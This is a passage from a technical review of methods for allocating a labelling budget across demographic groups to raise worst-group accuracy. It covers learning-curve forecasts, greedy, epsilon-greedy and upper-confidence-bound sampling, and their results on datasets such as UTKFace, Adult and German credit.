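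Their experiments varied the shares of two groups in five datasets while holding the total number of examples fixed. The average error was nearly flat over a wide middle range of shares, though each group's error could change considerably. This suggests that training to help the worst-off group often raises the average error only slightly. Reweighting the existing data helped most when one group was almost absent.

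The fitted curves differed widely. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, nearly all the improvement came from a group's own labels, with exponents of about 0.5. For women in the census data the exponent was 0.018, so doubling the number of women would shrink the own-label term by only about 1%.

Rolf and colleagues then tested the procedure on book reviews, with the genres history and fantasy as groups and the star rating as the label. They fitted curves to a pilot of 2,500 reviews per genre, calculated the split with the lowest forecast worst-group loss, and drew a new training set with that split. Over ten trials, this gave a lower average worst-group loss than equal or proportional shares at every training-set size they tried, without raising the loss over the population. However, the recommended split varied widely between trials. The share for one genre ranged from 0.0002 to 0.04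 for a new sample of 5,000, and from almost zero to 0.82 for a sample of 40,000, eight times the size of the pilot.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had similar trouble when they fitted the same model to chest X-rays. One coefficient was 278, with a standard deviation of 647. They attribute this to groups whose error hardly changed with their share of the training data, so the curve had no trend to fit.

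### Adding prices and priorities

Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, set up a more general calculation. The learner supplies each group's learning curve as a function of all the groups' label counts, the price of a label from each group, and a weight for each group's performance. The calculation finds how many labels to buy from each group to maximise the weighted sum of the groups' performance within the budget. If each extra label helps less than the one before, standard optimisation software can solve it.

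Their example is a program that detects deforestation in four countries from satellite images. Performance in a country is the square root of its effective number of labels. Each label from the country itself adds 1 to that number, or 0.5 in country 2, and each label from another country adds 0.3. A label costs 1 unit, or 2 in country 3, and the budget is 1,000. In the table, higher numbers are better. The label counts in the second and third rows are calculated from this set-up.

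| Plan | Labels from countries 1 to 4 | Lowest performance | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Proportional to area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 133, 467, 133, 133 | **18.8** | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 17.3 | **21.4** |

The last plan buys no labels from countries 2 and 3, yet its worst-served country does better than the worst-served country under equal or proportional sampling, because labels from other countries help and the plan avoids the expensive ones. But the equal-performance plan gives the worst-off country the best result the budget allows. It buys more than half its labels from country 2, where each label helps least.

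Cai and colleagues also ran a simulation of polygenic risk scores, which estimate disease risk from many genetic variants. They simulated people of European and African descent, trained a separate score for each group, and divided 5,000 equally priced samples between them. They measured performance by the average value per person of treating everyone whose predicted risk exceeded 5%. As the number of samples grew from 500 to 5,000, this value rose from 1.69 to 2.31 for the African-descent group and from 0.16 to 0.45 for the European-descent group. They designed the simulated disease to be easier to predict in the African-descent group and warn that the pattern is not representative.

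Sampling in proportion to the US population gave most of the samples to the European-descent group. Compared with equal sampling, it substantially reduced the value for the African-descent group and modestly increased it for the European-descent group. The paper's own method estimates the curves' slopes as the data comes in. When it weighted the groups by population, it did better than proportional sampling both overall and for the African-descent group.

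Cai and colleagues also tried always buying from the group with the lower performance. Every purchase then went to the European-descent group, long after more samples had almost stopped helping it. They treat this as a flaw, which it is under their measure, a weighted average. If the target is worst-group risk, however, buying from that group is correct, as in the earlier example where a noisy group receives the whole budget.

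### When the shares hardly matter

In some applications the learner can largely ignore each group's share of the training data. In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to recognise these cases in advance. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. For each dataset, they trained a network on a random part of the data and then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 11 new training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated each setting nine times.

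The table gives some of their results from fine-tuning the whole network. Each figure is the slope of a line fitted to a group's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, or the number of percentage points a group gains as its share rises from 0% to 100%. The comments are grouped by whether they mention the attribute.

| Prediction task | Attribute | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
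| | Race | −0.3 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Angle of the X-ray | 3.4 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Age | 4.9 |
| | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| | Random split | −1.0 |
| Toxic comments | Gender | 2.3 |
| | Race | 3.7 |
| | Sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| | Random split | 0.8 |

For sex and race in the X-ray data, a network fine-tuned entirely on the other group did about as well as one fine-tuned on the group itself. In the skin data, the same kind of change lowered performance by several points. With only the network's last layer retrained, no attribute made a difference of more than 2 points.

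Alloula and colleagues base their explanation on the list of numbers that a network computes for each case and that its last layer uses to make the prediction. If two groups' lists look alike among cases with the same label, the last layer cannot treat the groups very differently, and labels from either group help with both. They measure how far apart the groups' lists are by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that if this distance is at most 0.02 for each label, changing the groups' shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points plus any change in overall accuracy.

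The measured separation correlated with the effect of the shares, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when the whole network was fine-tuned or trained from scratch. Two large radiology models, each trained on over a million images, were also fine-tuned. Balancing the data by the angle or type of X-ray raised their accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference, as predicted from the separation.

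A group's low starting accuracy was a less reliable guide to whether it would benefit from a larger share. It predicted the benefit well for comments, moderately for X-rays and not at all for skin lesions. Any rule that buys labels from whichever group is currently worst off is therefore risky, because that group may gain no more from its own labels than from other groups' labels.

A learner with a pre-trained network can measure the separation on a pilot sample before paying for extra labels from a particular group. But small samples overestimate the separation, and the smallest group in the skin data had only 60 images. The study also compared broad pairs such as white and non-white, which could hide differences within each category. It divided a fixed total of labels between groups, so it does not show what a larger total would achieve.

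The shares can also matter less when the class of classifiers is flexible. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, compare training for the lowest worst-group loss with ordinary training for the lowest average loss. They prove that ordinary training does equally well for the worst-off group if the features reveal each person's group and the class contains every rule of the form "use f for this group and g for everyone else", where f and g are any two classifiers in the class. If ordinary training had left one group with a worse rule than necessary, substituting that group's best rule would have lowered the average loss without leaving the class, so the original classifier could not have had the lowest average. Deep decision trees can satisfy the second condition, but straight boundaries fail it because two different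 lines joined in this way do not make a straight line.

Singh and colleagues tested this on 36 datasets with five types of model, giving every model the group as a feature. For all five types, their tests on held-out data ruled out ordinary training falling short of worst-group training by an average of one percentage point or more in worst-group accuracy. A separate test on decision trees only two levels deep could not rule out a shortfall of that size. With neural networks, worst-group training sometimes performed much worse than ordinary training, so part of the result reflects how hard worst-group training is to carry out.

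The theorem concerns loss on the training set and does not cover errors from small samples, so it removes the trade-off between groups but not the estimation problem. A classifier flexible enough to treat two groups separately may also have to learn much of each group's rule from that group's own labels. The calculation for groups that do not affect each other then becomes relevant again.

### When the learner can choose only the source

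Sometimes the learner cannot request data from a particular group. A clinic or a survey panel supplies whoever turns up, and each source has its own price and its own mix of groups. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, study this situation, mainly for estimating the average of some quantity over a target population or within each group. They assume that the learner knows the mix of groups at every source and in the target population, and that members of a group have the same distribution of outcomes wherever they come from.

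In their example, a learner has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, and 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients are representative of the state. The learner finds out whether someone is active only after paying for the measurement.

Harding and colleagues choose the purchase with the largest effective sample size, which is the size of a perfectly representative sample that would be equally informative. If q_g is group g's share of the target population and the purchase yields n_g people from that group, the effective size is

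1 / (q₁²/n₁ + … + q_k²/n_k).

Spending everything at the rural clinic gives an effective size of 500, and spending everything at the urban clinic gives about 346. The best plan buys 152 urban and 424 rural measurements, which gives about 529. The learner then averages each group separately and weights the averages by the groups' shares in the state. Harding and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, no other combination of purchasing plan and estimator has a lower worst-case squared error, apart from terms that shrink faster than the error.

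The method extends to prediction, using a rule that takes the person's group as an input. For classification, the average excess risk over the target population is at most of order √(dk/n_eff), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n_eff is the effective sample size and d is the VC dimension within a single group. No method can guarantee better than order √(d·q_min/n_eff), where q_min is the smallest group's share of the target population. Neither bound applies to worst-group risk or to a classifier that does not receive the group as an input.

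The best purchase also depends on the learner's goal. To minimise the total squared error of the two groups' averages, the learner should buy about 600 urban and 200 rural measurements. This favours urban measurements, the opposite of the plan for the state average. If the groups have identical learning curves and the goal is to help whichever has fewer labels, the learner should buy about 294 urban and 353 rural measurements, which yields roughly 324 people from each group.

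## Sampling from the group that is currently worst off

A learner can also divide the budget without forecasting any learning curves, by following the greedy rule of Abernethy and colleagues and always buying the next label from the group that is currently worst off. In the form that Shekhar and colleagues analyse, it works as follows:

1. Buy a few labelled examples from each group, and put half of them in the training set and half in the comparison set.
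2. Train a classifier on the training set.
3. Calculate the classifier's average loss on each group's comparison examples.
4. Request two new examples from the group with the highest average. Add one to the training set and the other to that group's comparison set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Keeping the comparison set separate is expensive, since only half of the labels go into training.

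### How an unlucky start can starve a group

The first classifier misclassifies 15% of group A and 36% of group B from the earlier example, and no classifier can get A's error below 5%. The learner starts with four comparison examples from each group. The classifier has a 17% chance (0.64⁴) of getting all four of B's right. Suppose it does, and gets one of A's four wrong.

| Round | Comparison examples (A / B) | Mistakes (A / B) | Estimated error (A / B) | Next request |
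|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 25% / 0% | A |
| 2 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 20% / 0% | A |
| 17 | 20 / 4 | 3 / 0 | 15% / 0% | A |
| 197 | 200 / 4 | 18 / 0 | 9% / 0% | A |

A's estimate keeps improving, but B's stays at zero because B gets no new examples. B's true error is still around 36%, or higher if the growing share of A has moved the boundary away from B. The learner samples from B again only if a retrained classifier gets one of B's four examples wrong.

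If B's first estimate is too high, the learner buys more from B, and the new comparison examples bring the estimate down. An estimate that is too low doesn't get corrected this way, because the learner stops buying from B. A larger starting sample makes this problem much less likely. With 20 comparison examples from B, the chance of seeing no mistakes is about 1 in 7,500.

Shekhar and colleagues saw the greedy rule fail in this way on two versions of the two-Gaussian model. They ran it 100 times with a budget of 1,000, retraining a logistic regression after every purchase. The rule often got stuck at a wrong mixture, and its results varied widely between runs. Two rules that included some exploration approached the fair mixture.

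On real data, the greedy rule had higher worst-group accuracy than equal sampling on four of the five datasets that Shekhar and colleagues tried. When predicting sex from photographs of faces, with five ethnic groups, it reached 94.6%, against 91.9% for equal sampling. When telling similar items of clothing apart, it reached 92.4% against 89.3%. The gains were 1.6 points on photographs of animals and vehicles and 0.2 points on census incomes. On the fifth dataset, credit records for 1,000 people, greedy sampling was 0.3 points worse, but results varied by more than 3 points between trials. In the image experiments the learner drew examples in batches of 50, which may have made unlucky estimates rarer.

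### Adding random exploration

For each request, the epsilon-greedy rule picks a group at random with probability γ and otherwise picks the group with the highest estimated loss. The random picks protect against starvation.

In the run above, γ = 0.1 would send about one request in 20 to B, or about ten in the first 200 rounds. The classifier should misclassify three or four of these ten new comparison examples. That would raise B's estimate to about 26%, well above A's, and the learner would start buying from B.

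This calculation assumes that a random draw is equally likely to come from any group, a simplification Shekhar and colleagues also make. Abernethy and colleagues instead draw from the whole population, as in their blended target, so the smallest groups have the least protection.

Another option is to weight the groups instead of always sampling from the worst one. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of programs that predict people's movements, selects new users in batches and gives more weight to groups with low accuracy and to groups with few users so far. A group with a small sample therefore gets extra weight even if its measured accuracy is high only by chance.

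### Why too much exploration fails

Over many requests, the random draws alone supply each group with about a fraction γ/k of the training data, so no group's share can fall much below that. If a group's share in the fair mixture is lower than γ/k, the learner can never reach that mixture. Shekhar and colleagues prove that when γ exceeds k times the smallest fair share, the excess risk stays above some fixed positive amount however large the budget grows. With a smaller positive γ, and under their other assumptions, the excess risk shrinks to zero.

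They illustrate this with the two-Gaussian example, where the easier group u has a fair share of about 0.23. With k = 2, the highest safe rate is 2 × 0.23 = 0.46. They set γ = 0.5, which makes the floor 0.25, and u's share settles above its fair value.

The harm in this case is small. By calculation from the four means, a logistic regression trained on unlimited data, a quarter of it from u, misclassifies about 10.8% of v, compared with 10.3% for the best line. With 1,000 labels, that half a percentage point would be hard to detect among the other sources of error. The harm grows with γ until, at γ = 1, the learner samples the two groups evenly.

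The smallest fair share is not known in advance, and the threshold for γ can be low. If one of 40 groups has a fair share of 0.5%, γ must stay below 0.2. If a group's fair share is zero, any fixed positive γ is too high in principle.

### A gradient version for convex losses

Retraining from scratch after every label is slow, and the greedy rule's early mistakes make it hard to analyse. In the version of their work published in 2022 as *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy and colleagues avoid both problems by using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each example. The model has a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and the loss must be convex in them. Logistic regression qualifies, but neural networks do not. The learner first sets aside a fixed comparison set for each group and then repeats three steps T times:

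1. Find the group with the highest average loss on its comparison set.
2. Request one new labelled example from that group.
3. Move the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss on that example most steeply. If this takes them outside the allowed range, return them to the nearest allowed point.

At the end, the learner averages the parameters over all T steps. The sampling rule needs no random exploration, because the size of a group's comparison set doesn't depend on how often the learner buys from that group.

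Abernethy and colleagues prove that the expected worst-group risk of the averaged model is at most

lowest possible worst-group risk + WL/√T + 2R.

The middle term accounts for stopping after T steps. W is the largest distance between the starting parameters and any others in the allowed range. L, without a subscript, is the steepest slope of the loss. The theorem defines L from each group's average loss, but the proof works only if L also bounds the slope of the loss on each single example. Halving the middle term takes four times as many steps, and so four times as many new labels.

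R is the largest gap, over all groups and all allowed parameters, between the average loss on a comparison set and the true risk. It is a uniform deviation bound like e(N), and its bound depends on the size of the smallest comparison set. The guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the comparison sets.

All the risks here use the convex training loss, so the theorem does not directly bound the percentage of people misclassified.

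### Why the bound holds

The proof follows the risk of the averaged model back to the examples that the learner bought.

1. Because the loss is convex, the averaged model's risk on any group is at most the average of the risks of the T models along the way. Its worst-group risk is therefore at most the average of their worst-group risks.
2. Replacing every true risk with the average on a comparison set changes each of those worst-group risks by at most R.
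3. The highest comparison average belongs to the group from which the learner buys. Replacing that average with the group's true risk adds at most another R.
4. The learner draws the new example after fixing the current model, so the example's expected loss equals the chosen group's true risk.
5. A standard theorem about gradient descent compares the average loss along the way with the loss of any one fixed model. With step size η, the difference is at most ηL²/2 + W²/(2ηT). Setting η = W/(L√T) makes the two parts equal, and they add up to WL/√T.
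6. Let the fixed model be the one with the lowest worst-group risk. The new examples come from some mixture of the groups, and a model's average risk over a mixture cannot exceed its risk on the worst group.

The proof still works when the learner samples adaptively, choosing each group based on earlier results, because the theorem in step 5 holds for any sequence of examples.

### The smallest comparison set limits the result

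Suppose three groups have comparison sets of 2,500, 2,500 and 100 examples. For illustration, let WL = 5 and R = 1/√m, where m is the size of the smallest comparison set.

| Plan | T | m | WL/√T | 2R | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 30,000 more training labels | 40,000 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 300 more labels for the smallest comparison set | 10,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.15** |

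The 300 comparison labels lower the bound four times as much as the 30,000 training labels. With the original comparison sets, no amount of training could bring the bound below 0.20, and enlarging the other two sets would not help. With three equal comparison sets and the same formulas, the bound is lowest when the learner uses about 44% of all its labels for comparison.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that learns from existing data. Its bound on the gap between training and test performance depends mainly on the smallest group's sample size.

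The guarantee depends on the number of updates, so buying examples in batches does not improve it. A learner that buys 32 examples per update needs 32 times as many labels for the same bound as one that buys a single example. In practice, averaging over a batch makes each step less noisy and often helps.

### Why the faster method does not buy labels

Abernethy and colleagues also give an accelerated method whose error shrinks like 1/T. It starts with equal group weights. At each step, it multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model using the weighted average loss over all the data, with a correction based on the previous step.

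For any given model, the weighted average loss is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that this is because the average is linear in the weights. The sampling rule puts all the weight on that group at every step, while the accelerated method shifts its weights gradually.

After T steps, the accelerated method's worst-group loss on the existing data is within 2WL√(ln k)/T of the lowest possible. With WL = 5 and three groups, it takes about 210 steps to get within 0.05, while the sampling rule needs 10,000 steps to reduce its own WL/√T term to 0.05. But each step of the accelerated method uses the loss over the full weighted dataset, which a single new example can't replace, and no step adds a label. Abernethy and colleagues note that the method has no natural sampling counterpart. Its bound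 also doesn't cover the gap between the existing data and the population. A learner could use the method to train a final classifier after buying all its labels, but not to decide which labels to buy.

### Experiments on drug, crime and diabetes data

Abernethy and colleagues tested these methods on fully labelled datasets and simulated requests by drawing from the records. The experiments therefore test how well the methods find a good classifier, but not how many labels the sampling rule saves compared with equal sampling.

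The drug data covers 1,885 people, grouped by country into the US, the UK and all others. A logistic regression predicted whether each person had used cannabis in the past decade. The researchers used the same records for training and evaluation. To find the worst group, they used either all the records or only 20 from each group. The table compares the results with the method of Diana and colleagues, which retrains a full model at every step. Logistic regression minimises log loss, which is 0.693 when the model predicts a probability of 50% for everyone.

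| Method | Log loss: US / UK / other | Error: US / UK / other |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rule, all records for comparison | 0.411 / 0.589 / 0.477 | 16.3% / 29.7% / 22.2% |
| Sampling rule, 20 per group | 0.411 / 0.589 / 0.477 | 16.0% / 29.6% / 22.1% |
| Accelerated method | 0.411 / 0.589 / 0.476 | 16.0% / 29.6% / 21.8% |
| Diana and colleagues | 0.404 / 0.589 / 0.471 | 15.7% / 29.6% / 21.7% |

All four did equally well for the UK, the worst-off group. Twenty comparison records per group were enough, although the theory gives no useful guarantee for so few. The UK group's loss is well above the others', so even a noisy estimate is usually enough to identify it. The small comparison sets also made training much faster, because checking the groups takes most of the computation.

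An early version of the paper used linear regression to predict crime rates in 1,994 US communities, grouped by majority race. The worst group's loss fell during training, while the other groups' losses typically rose. The 2022 version instead used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with four racial groups and the accelerated method.

| Group | Log loss, accelerated | Log loss, Diana and colleagues | Error, accelerated | Error, Diana and colleagues |
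|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | **0.6196** | **0.6200** | 33.1% | 32.8% |
| Caucasian | 0.6161 | 0.6132 | **33.7%** | **32.9%** |
| Hispanic | 0.6127 | 0.6104 | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| Other | 0.5828 | 0.5804 | 31.9% | 30.7% |

The worst-off group, in bold, depends on the measure, because African-American defendants have the highest log loss but Caucasian defendants have the highest error rate. The accelerated method had a slightly lower worst-group log loss but a higher error rate for every group. A learner who cares about mistakes should check error rates as well as the training loss when deciding which group is worst off. In the early version's run on this data, the accelerated method put all its weight on African-American defendants within a few hundred steps.

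The diabetes data contains 101,766 hospital records, and the task was to predict whether a patient would be readmitted. The researchers defined five age groups and split the records equally into training, comparison and test sets. The sampling rule started from a model trained on 2,000 records and drew 32 at a time. The table gives its results on the test set, averaged over five runs.

| Age | Log loss | Error |
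|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.613 | 32.0% |
| 50–59 | 0.628 | 34.0% |
| 60–69 | 0.634 | 35.1% |
| 70–79 | 0.645 | **36.5%** |
| 80–89 | **0.646** | 36.0% |

The highest group log loss rounded to 0.646 on both the training and test sets. The theory predicts a small gap with about 34,000 comparison records, but few labelling budgets would cover that many labels for comparison alone. The rule lowered both the loss and the error of the two oldest groups compared with ordinary training. There was little room for improvement, since a log loss near 0.65 is not much better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for everyone.

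Abernethy and colleagues also tried the sampling rule on this data with a small neural network, using the final model instead of the average. No guarantee covers that case, but the worst-off group again did better than under ordinary training.

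## Adding a margin for uncertainty: the optimistic sampling algorithm

The greedy rule can leave a group with too few examples because it relies on an error rate measured on 4 people as much as on one measured on 400. Shekhar and colleagues address this by adding a margin to each group's measured loss, which is wide when the group has few examples and narrows as it gets more. The learner draws its next example from the group with the highest sum of loss and margin. This sum is an upper confidence bound, a figure that the group's true risk is unlikely to exceed.

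Optimistic sampling comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines by playing them. An optimistic gambler plays the machine with the highest plausible average payout, given the results so far. A learner buying labels looks for the group with the highest risk, so optimism here means assuming that each group's risk is as high as its data plausibly allow. If this upper bound is high only because the group has few examples, the next few labels bought from that group bring it down.

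### One round, line by line

As under the greedy rule, the learner buys two examples from one group in each round, one for training and one for comparison, and then retrains the classifier. The budget therefore lasts n/2 rounds. Only the choice of group is different. The learner first fixes a number ξ (the Greek letter xi) between 0 and 1. In round t, it follows the first of these instructions that applies:

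1. In the first k rounds, take each group once.
2. If any group has fewer than t^ξ training examples, choose the group with the fewest.
3. Otherwise, choose the group with the highest upper confidence bound.

Each request adds one example to each set, so the comparison set has the same mix of groups as the training set. A learner with separate test data could therefore combine the two sets at the end and train a final classifier on twice as many examples.

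The condition involving t^ξ is called forced exploration. With ξ = 0.5, it guarantees every group about 10 training examples by round 100 and about 100 by round 10,000. This minimum falls from 10% of the training set to 1% and keeps falling, so it cannot permanently hold a group above its share in the fair mixture. The epsilon-greedy rule instead sets a permanent minimum of about γ/k on each group's share.

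In the earlier run where group B got stuck at four comparison examples, forced exploration with ξ = 0.5 would have given B about ten more by the time A had 200, roughly as many as random exploration with γ = 0.1 would have.

### The three parts of the bound

The upper confidence bound for group g is

average loss on g's comparison set + e(N_g) + (2C/p_g) × [p₁e(N₁) + … + p_k e(N_k)].

N_g is the number of training examples from group g, which equals the number of comparison examples from g. p_g is the group's current share of the training set, and e is the uniform deviation bound.

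The greedy rule uses the average loss as its estimate of the current classifier's risk on group g. Adding the comparison margin, e(N_g), gives a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. An ordinary margin of error would be much narrower, but it is valid only if the comparison examples had no influence on the classifier. Here they influence it by affecting which groups the learner samples, and therefore what the classifier trains on.

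The remaining part, the mixture margin, is needed because the learner is searching for a good mixture as well as a good classifier. The current classifier may perform badly on a group because the mixture gives that group too little weight, or because the training set is small and the classifier is still far from f_p, the classifier that unlimited data with the same mixture would produce. The mixture margin bounds the difference between these two classifiers' risks on the group.

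Training keeps that difference small on average over the mixture. The trained classifier's average risk exceeds that of f_p by at most twice the sum in square brackets. But a small difference in the average can hide large differences on individual groups, and the constant C limits how large they can be. If a classifier's average risk over the mixture is within a small amount h of the lowest possible, its risk on group g must be within 2Ch/p_g of f_p's risk on g. (Strictly, this argument puts 4C in the formula where Shekhar and colleagues have 2C. Since C is rarely known, it can absorb the factor.)

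Suppose two groups each supply half the data and f_p has a risk of 10% on both. Another classifier has risks of 2% and 19%. Its average risk of 10.5% is half a point higher, but its risk on one group is 9 points higher, so C must be at least 4.5. A large C means that classifiers with nearly the same average risk can have very different risks on individual groups. In the earlier credit example, every cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same average error when the groups have equal shares, so no finite C is large enough.

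In one case, Shekhar and colleagues calculate C from how densely each group's members are spread over the possible features. Their calculation assumes that if classifiers disagree on many people, they also differ in risk. That isn't always true. If labels were coin tosses, for example, every classifier would have a risk of 50%.

These margins are too wide to use directly. In the two-Gaussian example with 1,000 training examples from each group, the comparison margin is 0.58 and the mixture margin, with C = 1, is 2.3, though no error rate can exceed 1. The bounds still rank the groups, but the ranking depends mostly on how many examples each group has, so at this scale the theoretical version samples the groups almost equally. With 500 training examples in total, a lasting nine-point difference in measured loss would move the split only from 250/250 to about 275/225, even without the mixture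 margin.

Shekhar and colleagues prove that the learner can drop the mixture margin if e(N) shrinks fast enough relative to the amount of forced exploration. For a class with finite VC dimension, this requires ξ above 2/3. When there are many groups, such a large ξ can keep the learner sampling them equally for a long time, because forced exploration determines every choice of group until t reaches k^(1/(1−ξ)). With ξ = 0.7, that takes about 214 rounds for 5 groups and about 219,000 for 40.

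### Setting the width of the margin

In practice, Shekhar and colleagues replace both margins with c₀/√N_g, where c₀ is a number the learner chooses. The choice can change which group the algorithm samples next, as in this example.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison examples | 100 | 400 |
| Average loss | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Bound with a margin of 1/√N | **0.22** | 0.19 |
| Bound with a margin of 0.1/√N | 0.13 | **0.145** |

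With c₀ = 1, the margins are 0.10 and 0.05, and the learner buys from group 1. With c₀ = 0.1, they are 0.01 and 0.005, and it buys from group 2. The choice switches at c₀ = 0.4.

It is unclear from the data which group is worse off. If the losses are error rates, they differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.7 points. A margin of 1/√N is about three standard errors of group 1's estimate, while 0.1/√N is about a third of one. If neither measured loss changed, the learner with the wider margin would make about 105 more requests from group 1, using 210 labels, before returning to group 2.

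A narrow margin may not prevent starvation. In the earlier run, A had 3 mistakes in 20 comparison examples and B had none in 4. With c₀ = 1, the bounds are 0.37 for A and 0.50 for B, so the learner buys from B. With c₀ = 0.1, they are 0.17 and 0.05, so it keeps buying from A. B's bound would still be lower than A's when A had 200 examples and an estimated error of 9%. A learner using the narrow margin therefore depends on forced exploration or a larger starting sample to correct this kind of mistake.

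A wide margin keeps the mixture away from the fair one for longer. In the two-Gaussian example, the fair mixture takes about 0.23 of the data from the easier group u, or 115 of 500 training examples. With c₀ = 1, u's margin at that mixture is about four percentage points wider than v's, so the learner samples from u even though the two error rates are equal. With c₀ = 0.1, the difference is about 0.4 points. The difference also shrinks towards zero with c₀ = 1, but it takes 100 times as many examples to reach 0.4 points.

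Shekhar and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. With c₀ = 1, ten times the value they used elsewhere in that example, u's share still moved towards the fair value, which it did not do under the epsilon-greedy rule with γ = 0.5. They consider this tolerance of a badly chosen setting a main practical advantage of their algorithm. When they tuned both rules well, the two had similar worst-group accuracy.

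The values c₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 in the two-Gaussian experiments came from a grid search, which means running the procedure with many values and keeping the best. A learner who pays for every label can't do this, because each trial would spend the budget again, but could tune the values on a similar dataset that already has labels. Without such a dataset, c₀ = 0.3 is a reasonable starting point when error rates are near 10%, since it makes the margin about one standard error. Other losses need a different value because their scales differ. Log loss, for instance, can be much larger than 1.

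### A version for neural networks

A budget of 10,000 labels means training 5,000 classifiers, which is easy for logistic regression but impractical for a large neural network. Shekhar and colleagues therefore made four changes for larger problems:

- The starting phase is longer, so every group has more examples before the bounds determine the purchases.
- Each request brings two batches of examples from the chosen group, one for training and one for comparison.
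- The learner updates the previous network instead of starting again.
- Each update is a single gradient step on all the training data collected so far, where the original algorithm trains to completion.

The network is then only partly trained when the learner compares the groups. A group can have a high loss because the network has not yet learned from the labels it already has, and more labels would not fix that. The algorithm's guarantee requires full training in every round, so it does not cover this version.

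### Results on five datasets

Shekhar and colleagues also ran the optimistic algorithm on the five datasets they used to compare greedy and equal sampling. A fourth scheme, natural shares, drew examples in the proportions found in the dataset. All the data already had labels, so the learner simulated purchases by drawing from them.

The researchers used convolutional neural networks for the three image datasets. UTKFace is the set of face photographs with five ethnic groups. FashionMNIST contains pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, which the researchers divided into five pairs, such as T-shirts and shirts. They treated each pair as a group and used one network to tell the two items apart in every pair. They did the same with CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, using pairs such as birds and cats. The pairs provide a controlled test with some easy groups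 and some hard ones, though they aren't protected groups.

For the other two datasets, they trained a logistic regression from scratch after every purchase. In Adult, the census income data, the groups were white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women. In the German credit data, the groups were men and women, and the regression predicted whether a borrower had a high or low risk of default.

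The table gives the final accuracy on the worst-off group, with the standard deviation across trials. There were 500 trials for German credit and 10 for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Optimistic | Greedy | Equal | Natural shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 94.6% ± 0.3 | 94.6% ± 1.2 | 91.9% ± 0.8 | 93.3% ± 0.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 93.6% ± 0.4 | 92.4% ± 1.0 | 89.3% ± 0.2 | same as equal |
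| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% ± 0.4 | 74.2% ± 0.5 | 72.6% ± 1.0 | same as equal |
| Adult | 80.1% ± 0.1 | 80.0% ± 0.2 | 79.8% ± 0.2 | 79.7% ± 0.3 |
| German credit | 72.1% ± 3.5 | 71.3% ± 3.6 | 71.6% ± 3.2 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |

On the image datasets, most of the gain over equal sampling comes from sampling adaptively, which the greedy rule also does. The margin clearly raised the average only on FashionMNIST, by 1.2 points. On UTKFace, the optimistic and greedy averages were the same, but the greedy results varied four times as much between trials, as one would expect if the margin mainly protects against unlucky starts. A learner collecting real data gets only one trial, so lower variation is valuable even when the average is the same.

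The gain over equal sampling is largest on FashionMNIST, at 4.3 points, because equal sampling uses three fifths of the labels on pairs that are easy to tell apart. The optimistic algorithm put the vast majority of labels into two hard pairs, T-shirts with shirts and pullovers with coats. Splitting nearly all the labels between these pairs would give each up to two and a half times as many as under equal sampling. An error that shrinks like 1/√N would then fall from 10.7% to about 6.8%, and the measured error fell to 6.4%. The easy pairs lost little accuracy because they need few examples and a flexible network can handle each pair separately.

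On Adult, the gain over equal sampling was only 0.3 points. White men were the worst-off group, and a logistic regression trained on them alone reaches about 80.5%. With enough data, every scheme came close to that limit. More labels could not raise it, though a more flexible class of classifiers might. When the budget was small, the adaptive schemes had a sizeable advantage over equal sampling. Natural shares also did well then, because white men make up 63% of the records and so received most of the labels.

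UTKFace was the opposite case. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who make up 14% of the images, and natural shares did particularly badly when there were few examples. But the worst-off group's share of the labels is not the only influence on the final results. Equal sampling gave Asian people 20% of the labels, yet its final worst-group accuracy was 1.4 points lower than that of natural shares.

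The German credit result is inconclusive. The optimistic algorithm leads equal sampling by 0.5 points, while each scheme's results vary by more than 3 points between trials. The dataset has only 1,000 people, and every trial split them at random into 700 for training and 300 for testing. The smaller of the two groups therefore has at most 150 people in a typical test set, and an accuracy of 72% measured on 150 people has a standard error of 3.7 points. Averaging over 500 trials removes much of this noise, but every trial uses the same 1,000 people. The average is therefore weak evidence about whether the schemes would rank the same way for other borrowers.

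### When the hardest group cannot improve

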